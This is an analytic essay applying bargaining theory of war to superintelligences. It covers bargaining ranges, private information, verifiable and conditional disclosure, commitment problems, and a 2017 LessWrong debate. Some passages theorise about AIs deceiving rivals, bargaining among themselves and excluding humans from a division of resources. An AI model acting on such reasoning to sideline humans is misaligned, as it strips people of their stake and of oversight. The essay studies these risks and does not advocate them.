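# Rationalist explanations of war, and whether transparency would let superintelligences avoid conflict

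## Why rational rivals should not need to fight

In international relations, rationalist explanations of war are accounts of how two sides that reason well and count the costs can still end up fighting. They form part of bargaining theory, which treats a dispute between states as a negotiation over something both want, with war as the fallback if the negotiation fails. Because war kills people and destroys things the two sides could have shared, both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the result it would produce. The political scientist James D. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist explanations for war* why they fight instead, and much of this work starts from that question.

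Some writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the same question. They expect there to be several superintelligences, AIs far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, with conflicting aims. They think these AIs could inspect one another closely enough to remove whatever makes rational rivals fight, and so would divide things up peacefully. On this view, humans would have no part in the division, because they and the AIs could not inspect each other in this way.

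### The puzzle

Scholars before Fearon had explained war in three broad ways. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs. Leaders may be rational but selfish, and enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or leaders who act for their whole state and weigh every cost may still choose to fight. Fearon took up only the last explanation. He thought the other two mattered a good deal in practice, but argued that judging how much required first working out what rational leaders would do.

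Many historians divide wars into unwanted ones, which leaders stumbled into, and wanted ones, which leaders chose as a gamble worth the likely losses. On this view only the unwanted wars are puzzling. Fearon thought the wanted ones were puzzling too. Even a government that expects to gain territory from a war, and does gain it, would have done better to get the same territory without fighting. The loser would also have done better to give up the land without fighting. Economists call such a war inefficient *ex post*, because both sides would have preferred the same result without the losses of war, unless one of them enjoys fighting for its own sake. Since both sides can foresee these losses, they have a reason to look for a settlement *ex ante*, before the war starts. Anyone who wants to explain a war between rational states therefore has to find what stopped them from reaching that settlement,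 not just show that war looked attractive to one or both leaders.

### The bargaining range

In the model behind this argument, two sides, A and B, want a prize of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. In a peaceful settlement, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight instead, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero and measured in units of the prize.

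A's expected result from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which comes to p − cA. B wins with probability 1 − p, so B expects 1 − p − cB. A prefers a settlement to war whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace at every x for which

p − cA < x < p + cB.

This is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, which is exactly what the two sides save by not fighting. (If either end falls below 0 or above 1, the range simply stops there.)

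If the odds are even (p = 0.5) and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A and the same to B. Together they expect 0.8 from fighting over a prize of 1, because the war destroys the other 0.2. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than war would. Fearon illustrates this with money. Two people can split $100 in any way they agree on, or each can pay $20 for a fight that gives them an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each of them at least $31.

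Other numbers move the range about:

| Case | p | cA | cB | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | A's share in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A is stronger | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| War hurts B more | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Same fight, prize ten times larger | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

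Peace in this model need not be fair. A stronger side can hold out for more, and a side whose rival has more to lose from war may get more. The bargaining range also doesn't determine which division within it the two sides will choose. In the simplest version of the bargaining, A takes a share and B must accept it or fight. If A knows B's costs and the odds, then in the even-odds case it takes 0.6. That leaves B with 0.4, which is as much as it could expect from war, so B accepts and A gets everything the two sides save by not fighting.

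The costs of fighting, cA and cB, are measured relative to the value of the prize, so they are large when two sides see little to gain from beating each other, even if neither expects much damage. If a fight costs each side ten units, cA and cB are each 0.1 for a prize worth a hundred units but only 0.01 for a prize worth a thousand. Settling over the larger prize would still save the two sides twenty units in total, but the range is so narrow, as a fraction of the prize, that small errors about the odds could keep them from finding it.

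### What the model assumes

Fearon treated each state as a single actor that suffers the harm of a war as well as receiving the gains. He noted that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate but clumsier name for his subject.

The derivation also uses a single p, as if both sides agreed on the probability that A would win. Fearon requires only that there be one true probability and that both sides know there is one. If their estimates differ, the bargaining range still exists, but they may fail to see it.

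The sums above treat each side as risk-neutral, meaning that it values half of the prize for certain exactly as much as an even chance of all or nothing. A risk-averse side prefers the certain half, which makes peace easier. If each side values a share x at the square root of x, a standard way to represent risk aversion, and war costs nothing, then war at even odds is worth 0.5 to A. A would accept any share above 0.25, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The same goes for B, so both sides prefer peace to war if A's share is between 0.25 and 0.75, even though fighting is free. With costs of 0.1 each, the range widens to between 0.16 and 0.84. The model excludes a side with a taste for risk, which Fearon compared to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets that he can expect to ruin him. Fearon doubted that many national leaders had been like that.

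Finally, the prize has to be divisible enough that some feasible settlement falls between p − cA and p + cB. If the only possible settlements gave A everything or nothing, neither would be acceptable to both sides in the even-odds case, since neither 0 nor 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Explanations that leave the puzzle standing

Fearon then used the bargaining range to test the explanations of war that his colleagues gave most often. One was anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce the law. The central argument of Kenneth Waltz's influential book *Man, the State, and War* is that wars occur because nothing prevents them. This explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose to when a deal would leave both sides better off. In a related argument, the security dilemma, a state arms to protect itself and so frightens its neighbour into attacking.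 If the first state foresaw the attack and armed anyway, the argument works only if there was no deal that both sides preferred to war, and the bargaining range rules that out. If it did not foresee the attack, it miscalculated, and we still need to know why the two governments could not have cleared up the mistake by talking. Fearon does return to anarchy later, but only as the reason states cannot make some promises binding.

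Another common explanation held that states fight when the expected gains exceed the expected costs. If the odds are again even, war costs each side 0.1, and A now holds 0.3 of the prize, then A expects 0.4 from war and prefers it to the present arrangement. But B, which holds 0.7, also expects only 0.4 from war, so it would rather give A another 0.2 than fight. A would rather have a certain 0.5 than an average of 0.4. A's expected gain from war is therefore a good reason to renegotiate, and the two can reach a deal without fighting. Fearon made a similar complaint about the usual account of preventive war, in which a side attacks because it expects to be weaker later. He said the people who gave this account seldom asked why the rising side could not buy off the declining one.

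Miscalculation comes closer, because it could make two sides miss a deal that exists. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and the arithmetic supports him up to a point. If each side in the $100 example is sure it would win a fight that costs it $20, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both sides that much. More generally, if A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, A will accept no less than p − cA and B no less than r − cB, so no division satisfies both once p + r is more than 1 + cA + cB. With costs of 0.1 each, that threshold is 1.2, so two sides that each put their chance of winning at 55% can still settle, but two that each put it at 80% cannot.

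Two rational sides can arrive at such estimates only if each knows something the other does not. Fearon relied here on the economist John Harsanyi's principle that rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. National pride might inflate a side's estimate, but that is irrational. Military analysts with the same facts might disagree because war is complicated, but Fearon counted this as bounded rationality, a limit on how well real minds reason. Rational sides that disagree can work out that each lacks information the other has, so each knows that its own estimate is suspect. Both would gain by pooling what they know, since a shared estimate would reveal the bargaining range. Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain the war, because something must also be stopping the two sides from sharing what they know.

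He applied the same reasoning to mistakes about an opponent's willingness to fight. Writers have said that Germany misjudged Britain's willingness in 1914 and that Japan misjudged that of the United States in 1941. Such a war can break out even when both sides agree about who would win, because one underestimates how willing the other is to fight over the issue. But German leaders could have asked London and St Petersburg what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. If the Germans could have believed the answers, they might have avoided the war.

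Fearon acknowledged that the historical record gives limited support to the idea that private information about military strength leads to war. If such information often mattered, a government facing an unexpectedly stubborn rival should have concluded that the rival was stronger than it had thought. He knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although they very often revise their view of a rival's determination. Real disagreements about strength may therefore result more from bounded rationality than from private information. This is some reason to expect superintelligences to be more peaceful than states, since they should be better at working out the odds from the facts they have, but it is no reason to expect rivals to disclose what they know.

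### Three explanations that survive

The first explanation Fearon accepted is that one side has private information about its own strength or resolve (how much loss it will accept rather than concede) and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. The second is a commitment problem, where both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. The third is an indivisible stake, a prize that nobody can split or compensate for, so no compromise exists. He regarded the third as logically sound but weak in practice, because states can usually trade money or other concessions. By the end of the article he counted only two real mechanisms, information and commitment.

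Researchers have also applied his list to AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on it to set out the conditions under which artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities as broad as a human's) could end up in wasteful conflict while each maximises its own expected value. Like his list, it includes private information and incentives not to disclose it.

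### The claim that superintelligences would never fight

An early and unusually direct version of the AI argument appeared in June 2017 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, which was not about war, compared an AI deciding whether to cooperate with another AI to an AI deciding whether to replace itself with a modified version. According to the post, the AI in both cases needs assurance that another program will serve its aims, but it cannot fully understand a program as powerful and complex as itself. The idea grew out of an earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, which offered a toy model of how a program could use mathematical proof to decide which successors to accept.

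The argument about war started in the comments. One participant said that an AI could not trust source code handed over by a rival, since the rival might have faked it, and recalled once concluding, "too strongly", that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war. Another disagreed, writing that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war." This commenter argued that war wastes resources and that agents fight only because they disagree about how the war would turn out, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome and trade resources in that proportion.

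The proposal to divide the prize in proportion to the likely outcome of a war is sound by the arithmetic above. It sets x equal to p, which always lies inside the bargaining range between p − cA and p + cB. With even odds, each side gets half the prize, which is better for both than war. The accompanying account of why wars happen is close to Blainey's, but Fearon had already shown what it leaves out. Another participant, who was reminded of reading Fearon, made the same point. They replied that competing agents will share information truthfully only if they have no incentive to do otherwise, and that where war is a real possibility, each has an incentive to exaggerate its power and resolve. They were more cautious about commitment, writing that superintelligences might or might not be able to bind themselves and that the idea of superintelligence doesn't settle the matter. They also doubted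 that a superintelligence must be a unitary agent.

The optimist answered by proposing devices such as a simulated war, whose result both sides would agree in advance to treat as binding, and by appealing to a demanding standard of rationality. Someone objected that this was like saying that rational players would never betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma as long as they could talk. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Someone else added that the players would need commitments they could verify, not just talk. The optimist agreed, but replied that sufficiently rational agents should be able to make such commitments, on a standard of rationality closer to the mathematical ideal than to human beings. When pressed, the optimist said that a notion of rationality does not deserve the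 name if it has agents missing outcomes that benefit them all.

That last step makes the conclusion true by definition. If an agent that fails to reach the mutually better outcome does not count as rational, then rational agents never fight, and no fact about AI could show otherwise. Fearon's states are rational in the ordinary sense that each does what serves it best, given what it knows and what it expects the other to do, and some of them still fight. The definition assumes certain abilities, above all the ability to prove what one knows and to make promises one cannot break, and it leaves open whether a real superintelligence would have them. The optimist did not claim that these abilities already exist, and conceded later in the thread that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which people know almost nothing, and that it would probably involve "all sorts of deception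 tactics".

### Three claims in one

The 2017 thread was about AIs facing other AIs. Writers who add that humans would be excluded are making three claims, and a person can accept any one of them while doubting the next.

The first claim, made by optimists, is that superintelligences would settle with each other. It depends on transparency, meaning that others can inspect an agent well enough to know its strength, its aims and how it will act. To test the claim, we have to ask how transparency affects each of the three remaining explanations of war.

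The second is that their settlement would leave humans with nothing, or with nothing they could count on. Peace between the AIs does not imply this. Two AIs that have come to terms must still decide how to treat everyone else, and the bargaining range applies to that decision too. An example from the thread shows how, though it was about a weak AI and not humans. An AI wants only paperclips, and its rival is certain to defeat it but would lose resources X in doing so. The optimist's advice to the rival was to merge with the paperclip-maker and spend X/2 on paperclips. In the model, p is 1, the range runs from 1 − X to 1, and the sure loser gets something because defeating it would use up resources. But the optimist agreed that if the rival could switch the paperclip-maker off without losing anything, it should. Then cA is zero, the range closes, and the weaker side has nothing to bargain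 with. On this reasoning, whether humans get a share would depend on how much the AIs would lose by acting without their consent.

The third claim is that humans are excluded because they are opaque. Machines could not check a human promise as they might check a program, and humans, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued, could not reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Even if humans do end up with nothing, opacity might not be the reason, because weakness alone could produce the same result. If opacity is the obstacle, better ways for humans and machines to verify each other might bring humans into the bargain, but if humans are excluded because they are weak, verification would only confirm that they are weak. In the theory of war, opacity is also a less severe handicap than the third claim requires. Fearon accepted that private information and the lack of an enforcer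 are constant features of international politics, present in the disputes that states settle as well as in those that end in war. Governments that are opaque to each other run a higher risk of fighting, but they still make deals.

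## Private information and when rivals would reveal it

Transparency ought to help more with private information than with Fearon's other explanations of war. If A attacks only because it cannot tell how strong or determined B is, letting A inspect B should be enough to prevent the war. Whether B would allow the inspection depends on what else A would learn and what A could do with that information.

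### A gamble worth taking

Uncertainty can lead to war without anyone making a mistake. Take the even-odds case again, where both sides know that war costs A 0.1 and is worth 0.4 to it. B's cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.25. B knows which, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. A makes one demand, and B must either accept it or fight.

A low-cost B expects 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from war, so it will accept a demand from A of up to 0.55. A high-cost B expects only 0.25 and will accept up to 0.75. A need only consider these two demands, because anything in between drives a low-cost B to war and gets less from a high-cost B than 0.75 would.

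| A's demand | If B's cost is 0.05 | If B's cost is 0.25 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | B fights, A gets 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.75 | 0.575 |

A does better on average with the larger demand, so it takes the risk and ends up at war half the time, even though it knows B would accept 0.55 whatever B's costs are. On average, A gains 0.025 from the gamble and B loses 0.1, so war destroys the difference of 0.075.

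Political scientists call this the risk-reward trade-off. Fearon showed that it arises under very broad conditions. If A cannot learn B's costs, and A's own costs are not too high, A's best demand carries some chance of war. In the example, A would make the smaller demand if war cost it 0.2, since the larger one would then bring in only 0.525 on average. It would also do so if it put the chance of facing a low-cost B above four in seven, or about 57%. A superintelligence with the same information and costs would make the same demand, because the result does not depend on A reasoning poorly.

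### Why B cannot just say so

Suppose B can send A a message first, and A plans to demand 0.55 of the prize if B claims low costs and 0.75 otherwise. B will claim low costs whether its costs are low or high, because the lie lets a high-cost B keep 0.45 of the prize instead of 0.25. A therefore learns nothing from the claim and goes back to demanding 0.75. Fearon proved more generally that, unless A picks its demand at random, it will make the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war will be the same as if B had sent no message.

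He found the same pattern in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already written to London that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want to reveal how firmly he was backing Austria, because that would make Germany look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

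B can try to be more convincing by doing something costly. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would embarrass a government if it failed to carry them out. But A will believe even a costly signal only if a high-cost B would not want to copy it. A high-cost B minds war more than a low-cost B does, so the signals that work are often ones that make war more likely.

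Suppose that once A believes it knows B's costs, the two sides split evenly what they would save by not fighting. With a low-cost B, the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.4 to 0.55, and the midpoint leaves B with 0.525. With a high-cost B, it runs from 0.4 to 0.75, and the midpoint leaves B with 0.425. Suppose also that mobilising B's army has a 40% chance of starting a war and otherwise convinces A that B's costs are low. A high-cost B that mobilises expects 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.415, slightly less than the 0.425 it would get by not mobilising. A low-cost B that mobilises expects 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.495, more than the 0.45 it would get from fighting outright. Only the low-cost B mobilises, so A can infer B's costs from whether it mobilises, but war still breaks out one time in five. If mobilising carried only a 20% risk of war, it would not be a credible signal,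 because a high-cost B would expect 0.47 from doing it too.

### What no procedure can do

Instead of making a single demand, negotiators can exchange offers for months, bring in a mediator or submit to arbitration. But for buying and selling, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure both sides would join freely can make every worthwhile sale go through, unless an outsider puts in money. In their model, a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. The seller gains by overstating its value and the buyer by understating it.

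War differs from the model of buying and selling in one hopeful way, since both sides can be certain that the bargaining range exists. In that model, certainty that a deal would benefit both sides is enough to make efficient trade possible. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, found that whether it is also enough for peace depends on what the private information is about.

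To cover every bargaining procedure at once, Fey and Ramsay used the revelation principle from economics. Under this principle, a neutral referee could reproduce the outcome of any procedure by asking each side for its private information and applying a formula under which neither gains by lying. If no such formula always brings peace, then no procedure does. Fey and Ramsay also required agreements to be voluntary, so either side can reject a settlement and fight, and it can base that decision on anything it has learned about its rival from the offer.

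If the odds are common knowledge and only the costs are private, a referee can always keep the peace by giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning. That share always lies inside the bargaining range, and neither side has to reveal anything. Fey and Ramsay showed that if costs might be as low as zero, any procedure that always prevents war must give each side, on average, exactly its chance of winning, however low its cost of fighting. Sides with lower costs can do better than sides with higher costs only if there is some risk of war. A side that can make demands may therefore not want a referee. In the example, A would get 0.5 from the referee and an expected 0.575 from its gamble.

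Private information about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Evenly matched sides each win half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time. A strong side doesn't know its opponent's strength, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. If war costs it 0.1, it will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 0.6 on average. Weak sides will claim to be strong, which is safe if the procedure never ends in war. The referee therefore has to give weak sides as much as strong ones. Each side must then get at least 0.6 on average, which is impossible because the prize is worth only 1.

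Fey and Ramsay's general condition uses the strongest possible A's and the strongest possible B's estimates of their own chances of winning. If these add up to more than 1 + cA + cB, no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. In the example, the estimates add up to 1.4 and the limit is 1.2. If war cost each side 0.2, the limit would be 1.4, and the referee could keep the peace by splitting the prize in half. A rich outsider could also secure peace by adding 0.2 to the prize, enough to give each side its 0.6. When the estimates are within the limit, some procedure will work, but the one in use may not. In one model Fey and Ramsay discuss, one side makes a single offer without knowing the odds. If it thinks all the possible odds equally likely, war can still occur until the combined costs are twice as high as the theorem requires.

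These results partly support the optimist in the 2017 thread on AI and war, who wanted superintelligences to divide things in proportion to the likely outcome of a war. This works as long as both sides know the odds, and neither has to prove how much it minds fighting. But they do have to agree on how strong each side is, and strength is usually more dangerous to reveal than reluctance to fight. The theorem also becomes harder to avoid as the stakes rise, because cA and cB shrink relative to the prize.

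### Whether two rational sides can both be optimistic

Some theorists have doubted that rational rivals could ever disagree about their strength in this way. Fearon noted Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree". If two agents are rational, and their rationality and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be the same. When two sides are both ready to fight, each reveals its optimism to the other.

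In 2007, Fey and Ramsay argued that mutual optimism could not be a rational cause of war. They showed that rational sides never fight in a class of models where war needs the consent of both. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that in these models a side can impose peace on an opponent who would do better by fighting. They thought this feature, rather than anything about optimism, was why the models produced no wars.

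In a simple model, A makes one offer to divide a prize worth 1 with B, a rival of unknown strength. Suppose B wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A strong B will accept no less than 0.6, and a weak B no less than 0.2. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is strong. If A offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If A offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak and gets 0.2 from a war when B is strong. That averages 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so A makes the low offer, and B fights if it is strong.

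A prefers peace here, because fighting a B of unknown strength would be worth 0.36 to it, less than the 0.4 it could have for certain. It makes the low offer because a weak B would accept it. Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic when it is strong, and A optimistic when it thinks a weak B likely enough to make the low offer its better choice. In this example, that means A puts the chance of a strong B below two in three. On these definitions, war breaks out if and only if both sides are optimistic.

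Fey and Ramsay also objected that in models of this kind, once B has refused the low offer, A knows that B is strong and would like to offer more, and only the rules of the game prevent it. But if A could be relied on to raise its offer after a refusal, a weak B would refuse too, and A would learn nothing from refusals. Fey and Ramsay's own 2011 theorem suggests that allowing more offers would not remove the risk of war, since it covers procedures with any number of offers. It differs from their 2007 result in who can start a war. Optimism can lead to war if either side can attack alone, but not if both have to agree to fight. The assumption that either side can attack alone seems to be the better fit for superintelligences that have no authority above them to stop an attack.

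### Proof instead of talk

The discussion so far has assumed that a side can lie about itself. Game theorists call disclosure verifiable when a side can prove its true cost or strength, or stay silent, but cannot prove something false. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that the ability to disclose in this way can be enough to reveal all private information. Economists call the argument unravelling because the secrets come out one after another.

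Suppose that B's cost could be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25, and that the two sides split the gains from peace evenly once A knows which it is. B would then get 0.525, 0.475 or 0.425, respectively. If A makes the same offer whenever B is silent, the offer will be somewhere between these shares, so B does better by proving its cost if it is 0.05. A silent B's cost must then be 0.15 or 0.25, which gives B a reason to prove a cost of 0.15 too. B gains nothing by proving a cost of 0.25, but A can infer that cost from B's silence. A therefore learns B's cost in every case and offers terms that B will accept.

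This works only if B gains from being believed. If A makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, it will leave a low-cost B with 0.45 even after seeing proof. That is no more than B would get from war, so B has no reason to offer proof. Unravelling can also stop if proof is expensive, or if A is unsure whether B has any, because B's silence may then mean only that it had none.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe how war can happen even when proof is free and everyone can give it. In their model, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 can make a sneak attack on either. Country 1 loses more from a wrong guess than it gains from a right one, so it doesn't attack when the odds are even. Country 2 can prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they will also find out where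 the weak point is. If country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely to be strong, a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out and the two go to war.

The same thing happens in the running example if proving its cost of fighting exposes a weakness that lowers B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4. The bargaining range for A's share then runs from 0.5 to 0.65, and an even split leaves a low-cost B with 0.425, less than the 0.45 it expects from fighting without revealing anything. So B stays silent, and A, again guessing at B's cost, takes the gamble described at the start of this section.

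If the two sides would split evenly what they save by not fighting, B will open itself to inspection only if this lowers its chance of winning by less than half of that saving. The saving here is 0.15, so the limit is 7.5 percentage points. Inspection would reveal a weakness that lowers B's chance by 10 points, so B refuses. If the prize were ten times as valuable and war did the same damage, the limit would be only 0.75 points. Secrets therefore matter more as the stakes grow relative to the damage from war, which is a difficulty for a theory about superintelligences dividing up the future.

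B's difficulty would disappear if it could prove its cost without revealing its weak point. As the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, unravelling works again if a side can reveal its strength while hiding a secret technology, but it may be hard to limit what an inspector sees.

### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed a different solution, in which a side reveals its secrets only to a rival that has already bound itself not to abuse them. The procedure has four steps:

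1. Each side learns its own private information, such as its cost of fighting and its weak point.
2. At the same moment, each side hands in a commitment device. This is a binding rule that fixes what the side will reveal, to whom, and how it will act, all depending on the rules that the others hand in.
3. If everyone has handed in the expected rule, the sides reveal their information to one another and carry out a settlement based on it.
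4. If one side has handed in anything else, the others reveal nothing to it. They share their information among themselves and use it to punish that side as severely as they can.

In the running example, B's rule would reveal B's cost and weak point only if A's rule leaves B with 0.525 and forbids A to attack the weak point. Under those conditions, B can safely disclose. If A's rule fails either condition, A learns nothing and B is no worse off for having made the offer.

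They proved that a great many outcomes can be equilibria of this procedure, meaning that no side would gain by handing in a different rule. An outcome can be an equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives each side, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without revealing their own private information.

If both sides disclose their strength, they can settle peacefully even in cases where Fey and Ramsay's theorem rules out any guarantee of peace. In the earlier example, where each side might be strong or weak, they can then divide the prize according to the true odds, half each if they are evenly matched and 0.9 to 0.1 if they are not. A strong side then expects 0.7, against 0.6 from war, and a weak side expects 0.3, against 0.2. A weak side would still like to pass for a strong one, but it cannot, because the division depends on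 what the other side has verified, not on claims.

The theorem assumes that each side can prove its private information but cannot fake it, can bind itself completely, and can read the rules the others have handed in. The sides also need a shared source of randomness and the same starting beliefs about what kinds of rival they might face. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no human institution or AI system has these abilities to the required degree, and they present the result as an ideal. Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, and the sides may not reach it because they must all choose the same one. War also passes both tests in the simple model, so two sides that expect to fight can hand in rules that make them do so.

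If B's rule is a program that A has to read, A may be able to find B's secrets in the code without revealing anything in return. (A would also need to check that B really runs the code it has shown.) B might write its program in separate parts, so that A can see how it decides without seeing what it knows. Alternatively, each AI could put a copy of itself in a shared secure box, where the copies can read each other's code in full but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what each rule would do and reveal, and report only that. If a copy tries to send out something that the other side's rule has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. This removes the need for a mediator, but both AIs have to trust the box.

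DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of it. It simulates the others and cooperates if they do. To keep the simulations from running forever, it occasionally discloses and cooperates without checking, which a cheat can exploit. If the program skips the check 1% of the time, their formula implies that the cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

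The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that agents able to disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium available, so if they fail to disclose, it must be because they cannot. One reason it gives for this inability is that a very complex civilisation's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise, so the only way to learn it might be to run resource-intensive simulations of what the civilisation would do.

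### Letting a simulated war decide

As an alternative to the binding simulated war, the optimist in the 2017 thread proposed a real war confined to 1% of the universe. If a full war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 and losses shrink in proportion to the war's size, the small war lowers it by only 0.001. With even odds, A then expects 0.499 instead of 0.4. With a simulation, the loss might be almost zero.

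If A loses the simulated war, it gets nothing, but a real war is still worth 0.4 to it. Unless A cannot go back on its word, it will fight anyway, so the agreement fails Fey and Ramsay's test of being voluntary. The AIs would do better to run the simulation many times to estimate the odds, then divide the prize in that proportion. Each would then prefer its share to war, so neither would need a binding commitment.

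The two sides would still have to agree on what to put into the simulation. It will predict the war correctly only if both enter their real forces, plans and weak points, so they would have to disclose this information, with the same temptation to exaggerate. A small real war is harder to fake, but a side with a secret weapon would have to either reveal it by using it before any larger war, or hold it back and risk losing.

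Another participant had what they called an amateur hunch that agents who know too little about each other to bargain may also know too little to agree on exchanging information. They suggested testing this with a game in which the players could agree to reveal what they knew before bargaining. The theorem on conditional disclosure shows that the hunch need not hold between ideal agents. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, strong and weak sides submit the same disclosure rule, so offering to disclose does not reveal a side's strength. But the hunch does hold for the low-cost B above, which cannot rely on A not to exploit its weak point and prefers the 0.45 it gets from war to the 0.425 it would get from inspection.

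In the conversation the optimist imagined, one AI says that it has a hidden advantage and wants a bigger share, and the other asks for proof. The first replies that proving it would waste the advantage, so they agree on a way of checking, and the second binds itself to give up the bigger share if the check succeeds. Someone objected that even mentioning a hidden advantage might help a rival to counter it. Conditional disclosure addresses this because every side makes the same offer whether or not it has an advantage. The same person asked what would happen if the hidden advantage were a way of cheating on binding promises. That objection is harder to answer, because the theorem assumes that no such way exists.

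### How states handle the same trade-off

Fearon observes that states rarely publish their war plans, because a rival who knew the plans would do better in a war and so in any bargaining before it. He illustrates this with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew far more than Russia did about how the Japanese army had improved. The historian Ian Nish thought Russia's low opinion of that army might have come from a Japanese policy of secrecy. Russia rejected repeated offers of compromise because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan might have changed Russian minds by revealing what it knew, but this would also have shown Russia what to prepare for.

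The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it puts the state's security at risk. They found this trade-off in the great-power rivalries between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in the disputes over Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War.

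Recent proposals for an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development face this problem too. Each government would need to see how the other was using its computers, without the inspections revealing the AI models themselves or the methods for building them. Under one proposal, called filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site where the computers are kept. Auditors from both countries can see enough to check compliance, and their reports are redacted where necessary. The proposers expect much of the secret research to leak anyway, because useful methods are often simple enough for researchers to remember after they leave the site. Machines could have a real advantage over states here, because a side can delete a copy of an AI that has seen too much but cannot erase a human auditor's memory.

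## Shifting power, first strikes and promises that programs can keep

Suppose A and B have no secrets from each other. They agree on each side's chance of winning a war and know what each would lose by fighting. They may still fight if one of them would later gain by breaking any deal they made. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

The political scientist Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thought that his colleagues had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Civil wars often go on long after the fighters must have learnt how strong and determined their enemies are. Of the 123 that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Britain's path to war in the 1930s is also hard to explain by private information. After Germany annexed Austria, a senior British official thought that Hitler might expand eastwards, but was not sure. A few days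 before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Britain became readier to fight as it learnt more about its opponent. This cannot happen in the usual models of private information, because a fully informed side always prefers making a concession, however large, to fighting.

### When striking first pays

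Fearon illustrates the simplest commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both lived in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a man who has been killed cannot retaliate later.

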